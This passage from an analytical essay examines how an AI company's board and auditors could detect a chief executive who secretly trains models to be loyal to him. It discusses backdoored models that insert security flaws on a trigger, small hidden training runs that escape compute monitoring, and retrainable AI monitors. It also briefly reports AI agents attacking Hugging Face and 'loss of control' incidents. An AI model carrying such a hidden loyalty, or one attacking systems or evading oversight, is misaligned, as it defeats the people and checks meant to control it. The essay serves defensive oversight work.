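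It also assumes that the executive will not return. Sam Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of being fired, and a chief executive with worse intentions could use such a return to remove the people who had opposed him. Similarly, dictators tend to make their largest and fastest gains in personal power after failed coups. A failed coup reveals a dictator's enemies and gives him an excuse to act against them. A board that tries and fails to remove a dangerous executive may therefore leave him stronger.

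So a board has to make several decisions long before it needs them:

- **Who can suspend him?** Whoever the board has named to cut off his access needs a deputy with the same powers, in case one of them is absent or takes his side.
- **What does a suspension cover?** Closing his own account isn't enough. It should also stop AI agents that are running on his instructions, and his power to order training runs or to direct the company's cloud provider.
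- **How fast does it work?** It should take effect before anyone tells him, since the graphic artist needed only an afternoon.
- **What stops a reversal?** Getting his job back shouldn't automatically restore his access to training. An outside reviewer could first have to examine what he did with it.

Speed matters because copying a model may not take long. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second, copying it takes

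8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. A slower connection would give the board more time, so limiting how quickly anyone can move models out of the company is a useful safeguard whoever the insider is.

The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution is an example of such rules. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare that the president is unable to do his job, and the vice-president takes over immediately. If the president disputes this and they repeat the declaration, Congress has to decide, normally within 21 days. Keeping him out takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. But the amendment covers inability rather than misconduct, the president chose the cabinet, and nobody has ever used this part of it.

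The power to suspend a chief executive can also be abused. A group of directors could use it against an honest executive in an ordinary quarrel, or a competitor could supply false evidence. The suspension should therefore expire after perhaps two weeks unless the full board confirms it. Because it is temporary, it does less damage than a dismissal, so a board can reasonably use it on weaker evidence.

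### What he leaves in the model

The closest counterpart to Lu's kill switch is a hidden disposition, a tendency trained into a model that appears only under certain conditions. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other institutions described models they had trained this way. The models wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and often inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

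Those researchers had put the disposition there themselves and knew what set it off. A board that has just removed its chief executive wouldn't have that advantage. It also couldn't find the loyalty by reading the model like code, because no single line contains it. The most practical precaution is to keep older versions of each model, with a record of which models helped to train which. The company could go back to a version from before the suspicious work began. If the chief executive had been in charge for ten years, though, there might be no version the company could trust completely.

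A hidden loyalty could also make leaving office much less of a loss for him. Some presidents have tried to keep power by choosing a successor they could control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev. Versteeg and colleagues found that two thirds of these attempts failed. Human successors have their own ambitions. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa backed Lenín Moreno as his successor, but Moreno soon supported the referendum that barred Correa from running again. A model trained to be loyal to one person might be a much more dependable successor.

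The chief executive could then retire on schedule and on good terms, with every account closed the same day, and still influence the company's decisions. A review of his last 60 days would find nothing if the training had happened two years earlier. For this kind of harm, it is better to time an independent check to an important training run than to his departure.

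## A worked example: revising an insider programme at an AI developer

Suppose the hypothetical chief executive's company already has an insider programme, and its head of security reports to him. Managers pass on worries about troubled staff, software raises an alert when someone opens unusual files, employees can call a hotline anonymously, and staff follow a checklist to close the accounts of people who leave. This programme is a decent defence against an engineer like Davis Lu.

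Then the chief executive starts his project. The personnel files show no warning signs, because he and his team are in good spirits. The software raises an alert when an engineer copies training data he has never used before. An analyst asks about it, learns that the chief executive approved the work, and closes the alert. In the third week, somebody rings the hotline to ask why a training run is missing from the board's papers. The head of security takes the call seriously and reports it to his boss. The exit checklist is never used, because nobody leaves the company.

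Everyone followed the procedure. The programme produced two useful pieces of information, the alert and the call, but both ended up with the chief executive or people who work for him.

### What to change

The company can keep its existing programme for ordinary staff, but it needs an extra layer for the few people who can order a training run, change a model's rules or dismiss those who check the work.

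| Safeguard | Finding behind it | Mechanism | Does it reach an executive? | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personnel warning signs | People at work had noticed worrying behaviour in about 78% of sabotage cases | Anger affects conduct, and a manager sees it | Mostly not: he may be content, and he has no manager | Look for acts, such as an order to hide work from the board |
| Access alerts | 57% of saboteurs had no authorized access when they attacked | Software compares an action with permissions or habits | No: he decides who has permission | Flag certain events whoever approved them, and alert someone he can't dismiss |
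| Hotline | Tips exposed 43% of frauds in a large survey | Witnesses pass on what they know | Partly: he has witnesses, but the recipient works for him | Send reports about senior people to a board committee with its own investigator |
| Exit procedures | 59% of saboteurs had already left | A former employee still has a way in | Partly: he could take files, but most of his power comes from his position | Prepare a way to suspend his authority, and check models after important training runs |

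The programme would flag events such as unregistered training runs, changes to what a model refuses to do, and copies of a model without its safeguards. AI developers run a huge number of small experiments, so the register should cover only models that other people will use or that will help train later models.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share information about how they use their computing power. This would help to reveal a large secret project, but it could easily miss a small one. Suppose that the company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the chief executive's team can add a loyalty to an existing model with 1,000 chips in two days, it needs

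1,000 × 48 = 48,000 chip-hours,

or 0.07% of the month's total. No one would notice that in a summary of computing use. The investigator therefore also needs records of which data changed which model.

### Two reporting chains

Multiplying the chances of noticing, reporting and action gives the chance that a colleague's knowledge stops the harm. In this comparison, every number is illustrative:

- Junior engineer: 0.78 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.35
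- Chief executive: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05

The engineer's chain gives a result nearly eight times the chief executive's if we use 0.78, the sabotage study's figure for noticing worrying behaviour. If we instead use the study's 20% for knowing something about the insider's plans or activities, the engineer's chain gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, only twice the chief executive's.

Sending reports to a body that the chief executive doesn't control might raise his last factor from 0.3 to 0.8. This and some other changes would have the following effects:

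| Change to the chief executive's chain | Calculation | Chance of stopping him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Witnesses are more likely to notice | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Witnesses are more willing to report | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| An independent body receives reports | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.12 |
| The independent body also makes staff more willing to report | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.20 |
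| There is an independent body, but AI has replaced most witnesses | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.05 |

Because the factors multiply, the smallest ones have the most room for improvement. Even if somebody always noticed, the overall chance would rise only to 0.09. Reporting and action matter equally because both start at 0.3, but a board can change who receives reports much faster than it can change how frightened people are. The last row is the most worrying because automation could cancel all the benefit of the new recipient.

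Published figures constrain these numbers only loosely. The sabotage study's two figures for noticing come from cases with less senior insiders, and no study seems to measure what share of people who know about an executive's plan report it. (Dyck and colleagues' figure for frauds that employees exposed, 17%, leaves out those that nobody exposed.)

There is slightly better evidence about action. In ACFE's fraud survey, organizations dismissed 52% of the owners and executives who committed fraud, compared with 75% of ordinary employees. If the same ratio applied here, the chief executive's last factor would be

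0.9 × 52/75 ≈ 0.62,

and his chain would give about 0.09. So 0.3 may be too pessimistic. But the survey covers only completed investigations, and a report that an executive buried would never have led to one.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

A board's investigator still depends on people inside the company for information, so outside evaluators could be valuable. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their job would include checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that this access had begun with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

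Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The lack of access to the architecture probably matters least for finding a secret loyalty, which would come from training.

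METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An engineer worried about the chief executive could therefore talk to someone in the building who doesn't work for him.

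Anthropic chose METR to evaluate it, which is an obvious weakness, but METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The consulting firm Accenture, another evaluator, looks less independent. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who depend on it financially, so Accenture's role needs more explanation than METR's.

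This arrangement could cover misuse by leaders, although that isn't its main purpose. Anthropic's constitution for Claude opposes illegitimate concentrations of power, and a secret loyalty would conflict with it. An evaluator who checks whether the company keeps its commitments would therefore have good reason to investigate secret loyalties.

Giving evaluators the same access as employees may not be enough, because a chief executive who hides a project from his own risk team also hides it from evaluators who see what that team sees. To detect such a project, evaluators need something most employees don't have, such as a complete record of training runs that comes directly from the computers. They also need enough people to read it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*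 that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On November 16, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these organizations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. A secret loyalty could leave traces in any of these.

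But the assessments are short and narrow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors still negotiating over small improvements in access.

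Apollo's assessment shows how a test for dangerous models can miss a leader who misuses them. Its team of six will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. If the chief executive decides what the developer intends, a model secretly loyal to him isn't working against those intentions. Apollo's researchers might still find the secret loyalty while looking through the training data for something else.

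The publication rules could also keep evidence against an executive from the public. The first evidence may well be something an employee says, and Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what the information was.

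METR suggested better terms the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to CNA, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. The interviews would help most here, provided that managers don't choose who takes part.

### The White House accord and state law

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of its message as "police yourselves".

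Each company promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator and to designate an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no standard way of testing. The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems. A company could therefore keep all these promises without anyone checking what its leaders do with the models.

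The board committee is more promising. It is supposed to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and make sure the company fixes any problems. If the auditors really report directly to the committee, their findings don't have to pass through the chief executive. The hypothetical company could also send hotline reports about senior people to the same committee.

Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement that starts in 2028, so it won't help against a power grab before then. The Decoder lists it among several state transparency bills that Anthropic backed. Unlike a pledge, a legal requirement can't be cancelled by a chief executive who finds it inconvenient. Its value against an executive's misuse of AI will depend on whether he can choose the auditor and on what the auditor has to examine. An audit of whether the company follows its own safety plan would cover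 a secret loyalty only if the plan forbids one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators. According to The Decoder, he has also called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Misuse by the developer's own leaders isn't one of them. Legislators could add it fairly easily by requiring auditors to ask whether any model gives priority to one person's wishes and whether anyone has hidden a training run from the board.

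### How the revised programme goes wrong

The new recipient may not be independent in practice. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, so he can choose its directors. A committee can also depend on a chief executive in less obvious ways, such as getting all its technical advice from his staff. Two signs of dependence are that the committee never asks for anything he hasn't offered and that it learns about important models from the news. If the chief executive controls the votes, reorganizing the committee won't help much, and the company needs an outside check, such as a regulator.

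An auditor without the right records can do even more harm, because a reassuring report makes people stop looking. GAO staff reviewed the logs of the accounts involved, so GAO could say it had found no changes to the Treasury's payment data. Even with the logs, that audit ran from March 2025 to April 2026, and Marko Elez had resigned before it started. An AI company could train several generations of models in that time. Every audit report should therefore list the requests the company refused or delayed, and the auditor should send urgent findings to the committee without waiting for the final report.

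The committee can also test the auditor. It could have a trusted researcher create five small training runs, each with a harmless hidden preference, and keep them off the register. If the auditor had only a 50% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five would be

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%,

so a perfect result would be fairly good evidence that the auditor finds more than half of such runs. It would be weaker evidence about a chief executive who tries much harder to hide his. The researcher needs written permission from the committee, or the exercise will look exactly like the thing the programme is meant to catch.

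False accusations are another danger. An executive who wants a rival's job could report the rival for secretive behaviour, and much ordinary work at an AI company is secret. Reports that arrive just before a promotion or a fight over computing power deserve more scrutiny, though people can discover real misconduct at those times too. The investigator should start with the model and its training records, which are harder to distort than colleagues' opinions. The accused should get a chance to respond as soon as he can no longer destroy evidence.

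Leaders can also use the programme against their critics. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had worked closely with METR on its report about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to thezvi, the stated grounds involved sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The company may have had good reasons, but other employees could easily conclude that talking to evaluators is risky. An insider programme that treats every disclosure as a leak would discourage them further. The committee should approve any punishment of someone who has recently spoken to an evaluator, and it should treat it as a warning sign if reports stop after a dismissal.

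Finally, monitoring gives power to the people who do it. A team that can read every executive's messages can find out who is planning to resign, who is ill and how the directors intend to vote. The chief information officer in Shaw and Sellers' case lost his job for monitoring key executives' communications, and a revised programme would officially give someone similar powers. The company can limit the danger by monitoring training runs and changes to models, and searching private conversations only with the committee's approval. Someone outside the security team should also review every search the team makes. Searches unconnected to a case are a bad sign, as is a steady rise in the number of people being monitored.

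AI monitors make this problem harder because the chief executive could have them retrained. A monitor from another developer would be more difficult to retrain, but the company might then have to show its most valuable secrets to a competitor. Running the outside model on the company's own computers would reduce that risk, but this would only help if the chief executive's staff couldn't change the model.

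### The case for leaving executives to boards and courts

Some people would object that none of this belongs in an insider programme. Directors can already dismiss a bad chief executive, shareholders can sue him, and prosecutors can charge him. A security team has neither the authority nor the training to judge a chief executive's strategy. If it can open a case against him, any disputed decision could lead to a security investigation, and he might avoid risks that the company needs to take. The security team would also be accountable to hardly anyone.

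State governments can also act. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

This is a good argument against letting the head of security decide what happens to the chief executive, but a weaker one against giving the board better information, because directors can't act on what they don't know about. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, as California's did, and a successful power grab might leave nobody able to bring one. Shareholders may not want to sue if the chief executive's plan makes them richer.

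Corporate law supports better reporting to the board. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, said that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. Directors can meet this standard easily, and shareholders rarely win. But in 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, after contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no system for hearing about food safety.

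The insider programme could therefore be limited to collecting evidence about a short list of actions and sending it to independent directors, who would decide what to do under ordinary corporate law. A chief executive couldn't hide from the board whose instructions the company's models follow, though he could still keep a merger or a new product secret from his staff.
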